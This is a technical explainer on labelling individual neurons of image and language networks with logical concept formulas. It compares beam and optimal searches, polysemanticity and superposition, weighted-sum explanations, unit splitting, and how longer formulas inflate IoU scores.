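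To calculate these bounds, they divide pixels into those with exactly one annotation and those with several. If a pixel's only annotation is *bed*, it can't also belong to *white*. For such pixels, the counts alone give the exact effect of each operator. OR adds the two counts, AND removes all the pixels, and AND NOT keeps all the pixels of the formula so far. For pixels with several annotations, the counts give only a range, because they don't show how many pixels two concepts share.

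In the following invented example, the unit fires on 100 pixels:

| Kind of pixel | Bed | White | Bed OR white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing, one annotation | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Firing, several annotations | 30 | 25 | 30 to 55 |
| Not firing, one annotation | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Not firing, several annotations | 60 | 70 | 70 to 130 |

The IoU is the number of firing pixels that the formula covers, divided by all 100 firing pixels plus the non-firing pixels that the formula covers. For *bed OR white*, this gives

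```
highest possible IoU  =  (30 + 55) / (100 + 90 +  70)  =  0.33
lowest possible IoU   =  (30 + 30) / (100 + 90 + 130)  =  0.19
```

The true IoU has to lie between these extremes, though it may be impossible to reach either one. For *bed AND white*, pixels with only one annotation are excluded, which leaves at most 25 firing pixels, so the IoU can't exceed 25/100, or 0.25.

The search must also allow for concepts it hasn't added yet. An example in La Rosa and Gilpin's slides from ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, starts with *dog OR white*, which covers two non-firing pixels with one annotation. Of the other concepts, the two that cover the most such pixels cover 6 and 5. After one more concept, the formula covers at most 2 + 6 = 8 of them, and after two more, at most 2 + 6 + 5 = 13. The search calculates similar limits for the other kinds of pixel, and together these limits give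 the highest and lowest IoU that any extension could have.

It then examines the most promising candidates first, which is why computer scientists call it a best-first search:

1. Calculate the highest and lowest possible IoU for every concept and everything that could grow from it.
2. Take the candidate with the highest possible IoU. If its bounds come from totals for the whole dataset, recalculate them image by image and put it back in the ranking.
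3. If the recalculated candidate is at the top, extend it with every allowed concept and operator. If it is already a finished formula, compute its exact IoU.
4. Discard every candidate whose highest possible IoU is lower than the best score that some other candidate is sure to reach. If one is sure to reach 0.31, for example, everything with an upper bound below 0.31 can go.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no candidates are left.

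Bounds calculated image by image are tighter than bounds from dataset totals, which can miss a limit within a single image. If a unit fires on only 60 pixels in an image and two concepts each cover 50 of them, their union can't cover more than 60 firing pixels there, but a calculation from totals could still count 100. La Rosa and Gilpin found that calculating image-by-image bounds for every candidate would take too long, so they start with totals and refine only the candidates that reach the top.

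When the search computes an exact score, it also updates the bounds of other candidates that share part of the same formula. For instance, measuring *(bed AND white) OR lamp* gives the exact counts for *bed AND white*, which the search can then use for *(bed AND white) OR pillow*. This updates 2,000 to 3,000 candidates per unit on average.

The guarantee requires that a formula never cover a pixel that none of its concepts cover. OR, AND and AND NOT meet this condition, but a bare NOT does not. "Best" means only the highest IoU for this probe dataset, vocabulary, activation threshold and maximum length.

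### How long the searches take

La Rosa and Gilpin compared four searches on 50 units of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. They used formulas of up to three concepts, the top 0.5% of activations, and a beam of five, half as wide as Mu and Andreas's. One search was a new beam search that uses their pixel counts instead of the rectangles in MMESH. The times are in seconds per unit.

| Probe dataset | Concepts | Ordinary beam search | Beam search with MMESH | Beam search with pixel counts | Optimal search |
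|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| ADE20K | 847 | 450 | 38 | 12 | 91 |
| Broden | 1,198 | 5,929 | 102 | 123 | 5,768 |

No pixel has more than one annotation in Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs, or in this version of ADE20K. The bounds for a given formula are therefore exact, and the optimal search computed the full IoU of only one formula per unit. On Cityscapes, calculating bounds with MMESH takes longer than scoring all the candidates in the beam search.

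If annotations don't overlap, AND always gives an empty mask and AND NOT changes nothing, so every useful formula is a list of concepts joined by OR. Formulas such as *river AND NOT blue* are useful only in a dataset where concepts overlap, but the optimal search is much slower on such a dataset.

In Broden, every pixel has a colour label and scene labels cover whole images, so very few pixels can have only one annotation. This probably explains much of the increase in search time from 91 seconds to over an hour and a half. For each unit, the search estimated bounds for about 128 million candidates, extended 354,000 of them, and computed 47 exact scores. The time varied between units, with a standard deviation of about 22 minutes.

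For the other two networks on Broden, the optimal search was slightly slower than ordinary beam search. It took 6,949 seconds per unit instead of 6,673 for AlexNet, and 7,699 instead of 6,556 for DenseNet-161. It is still a major improvement, because it can search billions of formulas in about the time beam search needs for 54,000.

For most users, however, the relevant comparison is between the optimal search and faster beam searches such as MMESH. On the single graphics card used in these tests, the optimal search would take about 34 days to label all 512 units of the ResNet layer with Broden, while MMESH would take about 15 hours.

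### How often beam search misses the best formula

La Rosa and Gilpin compared the formulas found by beam search, with a beam of five, to the optimal formulas on Broden. The formulas differed for 9% of units in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The pair's ICML slides add a fourth network, EfficientViT, with 26%.

Some of these differences are ties, where both formulas have the same IoU but join the concepts differently. Ties make up 17% of the differences in ResNet and 27% in DenseNet. They can matter to a reader, as a formula about ball pits shows in the next section, but beam search didn't miss a higher score in these cases. Excluding ties, beam search missed a higher-scoring formula for roughly 7% of units in ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 28% in DenseNet.

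The formulas that beam search missed usually scored only slightly higher. Among the ResNet units where the two searches found different formulas, the mean IoU was 0.073 with beam search and 0.077 with the optimal search. For AlexNet it rose from 0.046 to 0.049, and for DenseNet from 0.039 to 0.041. Across the whole ResNet layer, including units where the searches agreed, the optimal search raises the mean by only about 0.0004.

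A small difference in IoU can still come with a completely different description. These are three of the ResNet units:

| Unit | Beam search | IoU | Optimal search | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | indoor balcony OR indoor control tower OR home dinette | 0.0875 | (table AND dining room) OR indoor balcony | 0.1001 |
| 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.0435 | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool | 0.0466 |
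| 41 | butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat | 0.0687 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |

Unit 30 is a good example of beam search missing a combination, since the optimal formula scores 14% higher. For the other two units, the optimal formula is not clearly the better description. *Butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat* at least has two related concepts, and *pink AND mountain* scores only 0.0004 higher. A slightly different set of images could easily reverse the order.

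Most of the missed formulas use different concepts from the ones that beam search chose, and they often contain AND or AND NOT, as one would expect if the search discards concepts that score badly alone. In other cases, beam search finds the right concepts but joins them in the wrong order. For one unit it returned *(table OR sink) AND white*, with an IoU of 0.036, while *(white AND table) OR sink* scores 0.040. The first formula also excludes sinks that aren't white, because beam search added *white* last and could no longer apply it to the tables alone.

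These percentages are for a beam of five and might be lower for the beam of ten in Mu and Andreas's original method. The problem also occurs with a broader range of activations than the top 0.5%. When La Rosa and Gilpin used the highest of the five activation ranges for 50 DenseNet units, the formulas differed for 33% of the units.

### Operators for position

AND, OR and AND NOT apply to each pixel separately, so they can't describe a unit that fires on chairs only when a table is nearby. *Chair AND table*, for example, covers only pixels that belong to both. Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW to future work.

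In 2022, Harth proposed three operators that use position:

- *Chair WITH table* covers the chairs in images that also contain a table.
- *Chair CLOSE TO table* covers only the parts of chairs that lie within a short distance of a table.
- EXPAND applies to a single concept and widens its mask slightly, for units that also fire just outside an object's edge.

Checking distances at every pixel would take too long, so Harth shrank the concept masks to the unit's 7×7 grid instead of enlarging the activation map. CLOSE TO means within two cells. Shrinking the masks also avoids the blur from interpolation, but two cells are more than a quarter of the image's width, so "close" is a rough description.

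Adding the position operators to AND, OR and AND NOT made the search rely less on scene labels. Of 512 three-concept formulas, the number consisting entirely of scene labels fell from 118 to 59. This is probably an improvement, since a scene label covers the whole image while most units fire on a small part of it.

According to La Rosa and Gilpin, using these operators in the optimal search would require new upper and lower bounds for each one. EXPAND also covers pixels outside the original concept, and their guarantee doesn't hold for operators that do this. Adding the widened masks to the vocabulary as separate concepts would probably avoid this problem, but it would make the vocabulary larger.

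The choice of operators can also depend on the kind of data. Mu and Andreas applied their method to a language network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using concepts such as "the second sentence contains *couch*". They added a NEIGHBORS operator, which uses OR to join the five words closest in meaning to a given word. With this operator, a short formula can describe a unit that responds to a group of similar words.

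### Which search to use

If each pixel has at most one annotation, the optimal search is worth using. It takes about a minute and a half per unit with 847 concepts and less than a tenth of a second with 25, and it leaves no doubt about whether a better formula exists.

If annotations overlap, as they do in Broden, a beam search that uses either MMESH or pixel counts is a good first choice. Both return the same formula as ordinary beam search. MMESH was slightly faster for ResNet, but pixel counts are better for long formulas and wide beams. On ADE20K, increasing the maximum length from 3 to 20 concepts raised the time per unit from 0.19 to 0.42 minutes with pixel counts, and from 0.62 to 26.6 minutes with MMESH. Pixel counts also don't need rectangles, so they work for data other than images.

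A wider beam may find formulas that a narrower one misses. With pixel counts, going from 5 to 20 candidates raised the time per unit on ADE20K only from 0.17 to 0.20 minutes, so there is little reason to stay at five. La Rosa and Gilpin don't report how many of the optimal formulas a wider beam would find.

The optimal search makes sense after beam search for units whose exact formula matters, such as those a researcher plans to present as examples. It is not worth running on units that beam search leaves below the score cutoff, because it is slowest for them and the label would still be poor. For studies that compare the average scores of whole layers, the difference between the searches is too small to justify weeks of computation.

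As with single labels, the runner-up formulas are worth publishing. Beam search already has them in its final beam, and the optimal search could keep every formula that scores within, say, 0.002 of the best.

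## Reading a formula and judging whether a unit is polysemantic

For unit 106 of Mu and Andreas's scene network, the best single concept is *bullring*, with an IoU of 0.05. The best formula they found with up to three concepts scores 0.12, and the one with ten scores 0.17. The ten-concept formula uses OR to join bullrings, pitches, batter's boxes, baseball fields and stadiums, and courts for tennis, badminton and volleyball, and AND NOT to exclude football fields and railings.

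Nearly all of the eight concepts joined by OR are places where people play or watch sport, so this formula is much more plausible than *bullring* alone. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields. The vocabulary apparently has no general term for such places, so the search combined specific ones.

The exclusion of football fields shows only that the unit fires less on them than on the other grounds. At an IoU of about 0.17, excluding them would raise the score even if the unit fired on 14% of the pixels removed. The unit fires on only 0.5% of pixels overall, so it could fire on football field pixels nearly 30 times as often as on the average pixel and still get this formula.

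### Meaningful and mixed formulas

Mu and Andreas took a random sample of 128 of the layer's 512 units and inspected each one by hand, along with its ten-concept formula. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned some meaningful combination of concepts. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic. The meaningful units fell into three groups, shown in the first three rows:

| What the researchers saw | Units | Share of the 128 | Example from the same network |
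|---|---|---|---|
| A shared theme, with related names | 50 | 39% | towers, or bathrooms |
| A shared theme, with names that look unrelated | 28 | 22% | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a concept | 10 | 8% | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| At least some unrelated concepts | 40 | 31% | bookcases and fire stations |

When the names in a formula are related, a reader can usually work out the theme from the formula alone. For example, three units share the formula *sink OR toilet OR bathtub*, which suggests bathroom fittings. The formula covers only the concepts it lists, so it would be only a guess that these units also fire on bidets.

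When the names in a formula look unrelated, their shared theme is visible only in the pictures. For example, cots, buses and fire escapes all have vertical rails.

A formula such as *(water OR river) AND NOT blue* narrows a concept by ruling something out. It does not show which colours the unit prefers, so a unit that detects muddy rivers and one that detects green ponds could both have this formula.

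Someone who had only the formulas would often misjudge whether a unit is polysemantic. If the formulas of all 40 polysemantic units contain unrelated names, then 68 of the 128 formulas seem to combine unrelated things. For 28 of those 68 (41%), the researchers found a common visual pattern.

The 31% is also only approximate. As an estimate for the whole layer, it has a sampling margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. It also depends on how hard the inspectors looked for patterns. An inspector who misses a pattern will count the unit as polysemantic, but it is possible to connect almost any two pictures if one is determined to find a pattern.

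### Why OR is ambiguous

Suppose cradles, buses and fire escapes each cover 300 pixels of a small dataset, and a unit fires on 100 pixels of each and nowhere else. The formula *cradle OR autobus OR fire escape* then has an IoU of 300/900, or 0.33.

IoU depends on how many pixels of each object the unit fires on, but not on which ones, so the score is the same whether those pixels are the rails of all three objects or the cot's mattress, the bus's windscreen and the fire escape's steps. The unit detects one thing that the vocabulary can't name in the first case, and three unrelated things in the second. Even a perfect search over these concepts couldn't distinguish the two units.

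The two units would behave differently on other images, such as pictures of garden fences.

Some of the concepts joined by OR may also have little to do with the unit. When the IoU is low, OR can easily add a concept on which the unit seldom fires, so the last one or two concepts may reflect a handful of images. It helps to print, next to each concept, the share of the unit's firing pixels that fall on the concept and the share of the concept's pixels on which the unit fires. If three concepts account for 30%, 25% and 1% of the firing pixels, the third is weak evidence that the unit detects three things.

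### Exclusions that no image tests

La Rosa and Gilpin give an example of a formula that is accurate but misleading. For one unit, beam search returned

```
(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room
```

A natural reading is that the unit recognises ball pits as long as they are not in dining rooms. But the dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so no image could show whether the unit would fire on one. Flowers do appear in dining rooms, and the exclusion affects only them. The optimal search returned

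```
(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit
```

This formula covers exactly the same pixels and has the same IoU, but it applies the exclusion only to the flowers.

As with the white tables and sinks, beam search had already joined the two concepts when it added the third. The clearer and the misleading versions have the same IoU, so even a search that considered every formula could return the misleading one.

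For each concept joined by OR, one can count how many of its pixels the exclusion removes. If it removes none, the formula contains no information about that concept combined with the exclusion, and the exclusion should apply only to the concepts it does affect.

### From 31% to 85%

La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 random units by hand, but they looked at the formulas for all five activation ranges. They counted a unit as polysemantic unless all its formulas were related, and by this criterion about 85% of the units were polysemantic. They caution in a footnote that the evaluation is subjective and the numbers are only an indication.

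The rise from 31% to 85% doesn't show that units are more mixed at lower activations. With five formulas per unit, there are five chances to find something unrelated. If each formula had a 31% chance of looking mixed, independently of the others, the share of units with at least one mixed formula would be

```
1 − 0.69⁵  =  0.84
```

The close match is partly a coincidence, because a real unit's formulas are not independent, and formulas that each make sense can still be unrelated to one another. But the stricter condition alone could produce most of the increase.

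The count also depends on the rule for default labels. In the lowest range, 93% of the ResNet-18 units had one. If the researchers had counted these labels as unrelated, only about 7% of units could have passed, so they presumably disregarded them for at least some of the 15%.

The 31% figure refers to a unit's strongest responses, while the 85% figure refers to everything that makes it respond. A claim that a unit is polysemantic is therefore incomplete unless it includes the activation range.

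### Why a unit might respond to several things

One reason a formula can contain several unrelated names is that the vocabulary lacks the right concept. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) found a unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that fires on sheep, horses and cows, and appears to respond to their torsos. *Animal torso* would describe the unit better than the three names.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar unit in a ResNet-50. The unit responds to toy windmills and dog ears, apparently because both contain triangular shapes. Grouping its pictures by CLIP similarity separated the dogs from the windmills. Automatic comparison of pictures can therefore make a unit that detects a single feature look polysemantic.

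Another explanation is that the objects often appear side by side, so one blurred active area overlaps several of them. A unit that responds only to beds will often have active pixels on the pillows and curtains too, so adding those concepts to the formula may raise the score.

The unit may also make mistakes. Mu and Andreas list noisy activations, misclassification and missing concepts as possible reasons for behaviour their formulas don't explain. A windmill unit that occasionally fires on a pylon may be misclassifying it as a windmill rather than detecting pylons as a second concept.

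Finally, the unit may help to represent several unrelated concepts. Neuroscientists call this "mixed selectivity" in biological neurons. The best-known explanation in artificial networks is superposition, in which a network represents more features, or properties of the input, than it has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes these features as almost-orthogonal directions in the space of unit outputs. If there are more features than units, they can't each have their own unit, so some units must be polysemantic.

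In this invented example, two units represent three features:

| Feature present | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Boat | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Unit A responds to both cats and boats, which are unrelated. A later layer can still distinguish the three features, because only a boat activates both units by itself. But when a cat and a car appear together, both units have a value of 1, and the later layer mistakes this for a strong response to a boat. If cats and cars seldom appear together, the network can represent a third feature while making only a few mistakes. With hundreds of units, the directions can overlap much less than they do here.

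Superposition works best for features that are absent from most inputs and rarely occur together. If the concepts in a formula often appear in the same image, blurred activation maps are a more likely explanation than superposition.

Even when a unit does respond to unrelated concepts, superposition may not be the cause. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that polysemanticity and superposition are related but distinct, and that superposition may cause some of the polysemantic units seen in practice. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) also mentions other causes. One such cause is chance. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues showed mathematically that features can collide in a network's random starting weights. This can produce polysemantic units even when there are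 more units than features.

### Concepts spread over many units

In the cat and car example, neither unit represents boats by itself. Fong and Vedaldi measured how common this is in AlexNet. For each of 682 Broden concepts with outlines, they compared the best single unit in a layer with a weighted combination of all the units. The combination predicts concept c at a pixel if

```
Σ  w_k × [a_k > T_k]   >   0
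k
```

The bracket is 1 if unit k fires at that pixel and 0 otherwise, so each firing unit adds its weight w_k to the total. The researchers learned the weights from one set of images and measured IoU on another.

The combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts in the last convolutional layer and 91.6% in the first. Most of the exceptions were very small objects or concepts with few examples, for which it is hard to learn good weights.

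Fong and Vedaldi also tried smaller combinations in the last layer. Average scores peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The best single unit often missed its concept entirely. In many pictures of dogs, for example, the mask of the best unit for dogs didn't overlap the dog, often because no activation passed the threshold.

Mu and Andreas acknowledge that explanations of single units can't detect concepts spread over several units, so a network may locate dogs well even if *dog* appears nowhere in its list of labels. A network with a polysemantic unit also doesn't necessarily confuse that unit's concepts, since other units can show which one is present.

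### Weighted sums instead of formulas

In a logical formula, a concept is either in or out. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, describe units with weighted sums instead. For example, an explanation with the concepts *dog* and *pet* predicts that the unit's activation on image x is

```
s(x)  =  w₁ × P(dog | x)  +  w₂ × P(pet | x)
```

where P is the probability that the image shows the concept. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. The method picks up to ten concepts and fits the weights to the unit's average activation on each image.

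Oikarinen and Weng wanted to explain a unit's whole range of activations because the highest ones account for only part of what it does. They set units of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 10% of images that activated a unit most accounted for 31% of its total effect.

In one of their examples, unit 136, the highest activations come from snow and skiing and the lower ones from dog-like animals. The explanation begins

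```
2.78 × snowmobile  +  2.60 × ski  +  1.97 × sled
```

Methods that look only at the highest activations miss the dogs. The researchers describe these as two distinct roles, but they may be connected. Many of the dogs in ImageNet appear in snow because it has a class for dog sleds and several for huskies and similar breeds.

To compare explanations, Oikarinen and Weng used them to predict activations on images they had not used for fitting. These are the average correlations between predicted and real activations:

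| Explanation | ResNet-50, objects | ResNet-18, scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Weighted sum, human labels | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Weighted sum, SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Part of the improvement probably comes from using several concepts instead of one. Even so, a correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14% of the variation in a unit's activation.

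The researchers also replaced a unit's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the network's loss changed. A score of 1 means the prediction works as well as the real activations, and 0 means it is no better than always using the unit's average. The SigLIP sums scored 0.07 and network dissection scored 0.02, so both leave out most of what the network uses the unit for.

Oikarinen and Weng prefer weighted sums to logical formulas because sums don't reduce activations to firing or not firing, and because they are faster to find, at about four seconds per unit. But giving *blue* a negative weight lowers the prediction for every image with something blue in it, while *water AND NOT blue* excludes only blue water. Their version also works with whole images, so it can't show which part of an image the unit responds to. And a weighted sum of cots, buses and fire escapes is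 just as ambiguous as the formula that joins them with OR.

### Tracing a unit's inputs

Looking at what activates a unit can help to distinguish one unnamed pattern from several unrelated ones. Before any ReLU, a unit's value is a weighted sum of values from the previous layer. Suppose a unit adds 2 × fur, 3 × chrome and 1 × edges, where fur, chrome and edges are units in that layer:

| Image | From fur | From chrome | From edges | Total |
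|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Car | 0 | 9 | 2 | 11 |

The totals are almost equal, but they come from different inputs, and the cosine similarity between the two rows of contributions is only 0.05. Cots and buses should activate mostly the same inputs to a unit that detects vertical rails, so the similarity should be much higher.

Dreyer and colleagues use this idea to split units. They take the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly, calculate the contribution of each unit in the previous layer, and use k-means to divide the images into two groups by these contributions. Each group represents a "virtual" unit, and a new image belongs to whichever group has the more similar contributions. One unit's images separate into printed letters and orcas, and another's into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard.

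K-means set to two groups always produces two, so the split alone is not evidence that a unit is polysemantic. The pictures in the two groups must also differ clearly. To estimate how many units are polysemantic, Dreyer and colleagues grouped each unit's pictures by CLIP similarity. A few hundred of the 2,048 units in the ResNet-50 layer appeared polysemantic. But CLIP similarity also separated the windmills from the dog ears, so some of these units may have a single theme.

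Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned the comparison of inputs into an explicit test. If a unit matters for two ImageNet classes, they average the contributions over the training images of each class. They call the unit polysemantic if the cosine similarity of the two averages is below 0.5. Unit 1660 of a ResNet-50 matters for digital clocks and cauliflowers. Its similarity is 0.47, so with a slightly lower cutoff it would not have been classified as polysemantic.

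They then change the network so that separate units handle the two concepts. Applied to the fur and chrome example, the method would give

```
part 1    =  2 × fur  +  edges
part 2    =  3 × chrome  +  edges
residual  =  edges
original  =  part 1  +  part 2  −  residual
```

For the cat, this gives 10 + 2 − 2 = 10, as before, so the network's output doesn't change. Across all the polysemantic units in the layer, the first part had on average 114% of the original activation on images of its own class and −9% on images of the other class. For the second part, the averages were 125% and −21%. The method needs class labels and separates only two concepts at a time.

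*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) removed both limits. It groups a unit's strongest activations by their inputs and lets the clustering algorithm choose the number of groups. It divides shared weights equally, so the parts in the example would be 2 × fur + 0.5 × edges and 3 × chrome + 0.5 × edges, which add up to the original without a residual.

When DUNE was tested on DINOv2, a large vision model, the average similarity score among each unit's top images rose from 36.2 for the original units to 64.9 for the parts, while accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 84.3%.

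They also compared DUNE with sparse autoencoders, which learn a larger set of features to reconstruct a layer's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, calls sparse autoencoders a key tool for automating interpretability. The autoencoder with the most similar top images scored 56.9 and reduced accuracy to 82.9%, so DUNE seems better when the network's behaviour must not change. But DUNE splits each unit separately, so parts of different units may represent the same concept, and a reader has many more units to go through.

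For language models, Liu and colleagues split the explanation of a neuron rather than its weights. Their system breaks a broad description into single ideas and groups these by meaning. It then checks each group's description against the neuron's activations and revises it.

A unit may detect a single concept even when its inputs differ. The dog-head unit in InceptionV1 receives its activation from different units when the head faces left and when it faces right, so these methods might split it in two. Dreyer and colleagues raise the related question of whether to separate pictures that look different to people or only those that differ for the model.

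### Deciding about a particular unit

This table shows what to expect from a unit whose formula lists several concepts:

| Test | One unnamed pattern | Objects that appear together | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with only one of the listed concepts | Fires where the pattern is visible | Fires for only one of the concepts | Fires for each concept |
| Other objects with the same pattern | Fires | Doesn't fire | Doesn't fire |
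| Inputs from the previous layer | Similar | Similar | Usually different |

None of these tests can show whether unrelated concepts share a unit because of superposition or because of chance. To run them:

1. Simplify the formula. Drop concepts that account for hardly any of the unit's firing pixels, and attach each exclusion only to the concepts from which it removes pixels.
2. Look at images for each concept alone. Choose them at random from those that contain one listed concept and none of the others, since the top images may all show the same one. Note which part of the object is active.
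3. Check how often the concepts appear together. If the unit fires on pillows only when there is a bed in the picture, remove *pillow*.
4. Test a broader concept. If the active regions share something, add a name for it and repeat the search, using the kind of model-made masks described in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*. Then try things that the old formula didn't list. For unit 106, a high score for *sports field* on the same images would add little, because it covers much the same pixels as the list. A response to cricket grounds would be better evidence.
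5. Change the probe dataset, preferably to one where the listed objects appear in different surroundings. Keep the activation threshold at its old value, because a new threshold can change the label by itself. If a concept drops out of the formula, check that the new images contain enough examples of it.
6. If the pictures leave room for doubt, compare the inputs from the previous layer.
7. Ask at least two people to judge the unit separately, and let them answer "undecided". Publish the verdict with the activation range and the concepts, such as "polysemantic in the top 0.5%: bookcases and fire stations".

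## Checking whether a higher score means a better explanation

When Mu and Andreas raised the maximum length of a formula from one concept to ten, the mean IoU of the 512 units in their scene network rose 68%, from 0.059 to 0.099. The share of labels unique to one unit also rose, from 42% to 100%. They take the first result as a sign that formulas capture behaviour that single names miss, and the second as a sign that units are more specialised than network dissection suggests. Both conclusions may be right, but these results don't establish either one, because both numbers would rise even if the added concepts meant nothing.

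### Why longer formulas score higher

Lengthening a formula never has to lower its score, because adding AND NOT with a concept that doesn't overlap with it leaves its mask unchanged. In practice, at least one concept will nearly always raise the score, if only by luck.

Suppose a formula covers 200 firing pixels and the union has 2,000, so its IoU is 0.100. The vocabulary also contains *harp*, which covers 100 pixels in a handful of images. In one of them, the harp stands next to something the unit really does detect, and the blurred active area spills over onto 20 harp pixels. The search therefore adds *OR harp*. On new images, where the formula without the harp again scores 0.100, the unit hardly ever fires on harps:

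| Images | Firing pixels added by *harp* | Non-firing pixels added | New IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used for the search | 20 | 80 | 220/2,080 = 0.106 |
| New | 1 | 99 | 201/2,099 = 0.096 |

This is overfitting, because the longer formula fits the images used for the search more closely but describes the unit less accurately. La Rosa and Gilpin note that their estimate of the highest reachable IoU would approach 1 if formulas could have any length. Real scores would stay below 1 because no formula can separate two pixels with identical annotations. In Mu and Andreas's scene network, the scores level off at about ten concepts per formula, while in their language network they keep rising past thirty.

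The uniqueness figures are even weaker evidence. The 42% is the share of single-concept labels, not of units, that are unique. Each of these labels occurs 2.61 times on average, so the 512 units share about 196 labels, and only about 82 units (16%) have a label that no other unit has. At three concepts, 97% of the labels are already unique.

Random labels would score just as well on uniqueness. If each unit's label were a concept drawn at random from the 1,105 in the vocabulary, about 79% of the labels would be unique. If it were drawn from the 12 billion formulas of up to three concepts, practically all of them would be. Two formulas also count as different even if they differ in only one of ten concepts. The four units that share *pillow OR (bed AND bedroom)* when formulas are limited to three concepts all have different formulas when the limit is ten, but this may only mean that the last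 few concepts differ. Measuring how much the masks of two formulas overlap would be a better test of whether their units differ.

### New images and shuffled images

The simplest remedy is to search on one set of images and report the score on another, keeping the activation threshold unchanged. The split has to be by image because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are nearly identical. Fong and Vedaldi did this for their weighted combinations of units, as did Oikarinen and Weng for their weighted sums of concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend separate images for all evaluations of this kind, but Mu and Andreas's averages seem to come from the same images that guided the search. Splitting is harder for rare concepts, since an even split of a concept with ten images leaves only five on each side.

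A second remedy is to run the whole search on data that contains nothing to find. La Rosa and colleagues did this with untrained networks, but only to recognise default labels. To measure how much length adds to the score, one could shuffle the images, as suggested earlier for setting the score cutoff, and search for formulas of one, three and ten concepts. If the mean score on the shuffled data rose by 0.01 as formulas got longer, about a quarter of Mu and Andreas's gain of 0.04 could be due to length alone. Researchers don't seem to have published a curve of score against formula length for shuffled data.

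### Splitting the score into coverage and accuracy

IoU combines two questions that a reader may want to keep apart. La Rosa and colleagues report them separately:

```
activation coverage  =  shared pixels / firing pixels
detection accuracy   =  shared pixels / labelled pixels
```

Activation coverage is the share of the unit's firing that the label explains. Detection accuracy is the share of the labelled area on which the unit fires. The union is the firing pixels plus the labelled pixels minus the shared ones, and dividing this by the shared pixels gives

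```
1/IoU  =  1/coverage  +  1/accuracy  −  1
```

For the river and water example, the two parts look like this:

| Formula | Coverage | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.161 |
| river OR water | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.206 |
| (river OR water) AND NOT blue | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.300 |

Adding a term with OR can't lower coverage, and adding one with AND NOT can't raise it. Here, the OR term explains much more of the firing but lowers accuracy somewhat. The AND NOT term then restores the accuracy with little loss of coverage, so the formula improves on the name in the way it should.

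Real formulas improve much less. La Rosa and colleagues compared single labels with formulas of three concepts, using the top 0.5% of activations in a ResNet-18:

| Average over units | Single label | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Activation coverage | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Detection accuracy | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Share of images with the label where the unit fires on it | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Similarity of activations when only the labelled area is visible | 0.62 | 0.57 |

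The score rises by more than half, but coverage barely changes. On average, a single name leaves 86% of the unit's strongest firing unexplained, compared with 85% for a formula. Single names do slightly better in the last two rows, though the differences are small compared with the variation between units.

Average IoU can rise a lot when neither average coverage nor average accuracy does, because the equation holds for each unit but not for averages, and a unit's IoU is low whenever either its coverage or its accuracy is low. In a layer where half the units have a coverage of 0.25 and an accuracy of 0.05, and the other half have the reverse, both averages are 0.15 and every unit has an IoU of 0.043. If every unit instead had 0.15 for both, the averages would be the same but the IoU would be 0.081.

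Something similar probably happened here. The standard deviation of coverage fell from 0.17 with single labels to 0.10 with formulas, and that of accuracy fell from 0.15 to 0.10. Formulas seem to replace many lopsided labels with more balanced ones. An example of a lopsided label is a large concept that contains most of a neuron's firing, even though the neuron is inactive over most of the concept. Using more balanced labels is an improvement, but a different one from what the rise in score from 0.05 to 0.08 suggests.

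### Deciding when to stop adding concepts

A third remedy for overfitting is to subtract a penalty from the IoU for each concept in the formula. For unit 106, the sports-field unit, the first two additions raised the IoU from 0.05 to 0.12, or 0.035 each. The next seven raised it to 0.17, or about 0.007 each. With a penalty of 0.01 per concept, the three-concept formula scores highest, at 0.09, compared with 0.07 for ten concepts and 0.04 for one. The weakness of this rule is that someone has to choose the size of the penalty.

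Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021), in *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, use a second measure, detection accuracy, to decide when to stop the search, so they don't have to choose a maximum formula length. They object that researchers use IoU both to find formulas and to judge them, so formulas score higher than single labels by design. Their version of detection accuracy counts images instead of pixels. It is the share of images, among those containing what the explanation describes, in which the unit fires somewhere on it.

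Three-concept formulas score higher than single names on IoU for 99.8% of the units in a ResNet-18, but on detection accuracy for only 43%. In AlexNet, they score higher on detection accuracy for 61% of units, so the result also depends on the network. As the maximum formula length grows from one to ten, average IoU rises and average detection accuracy generally falls.

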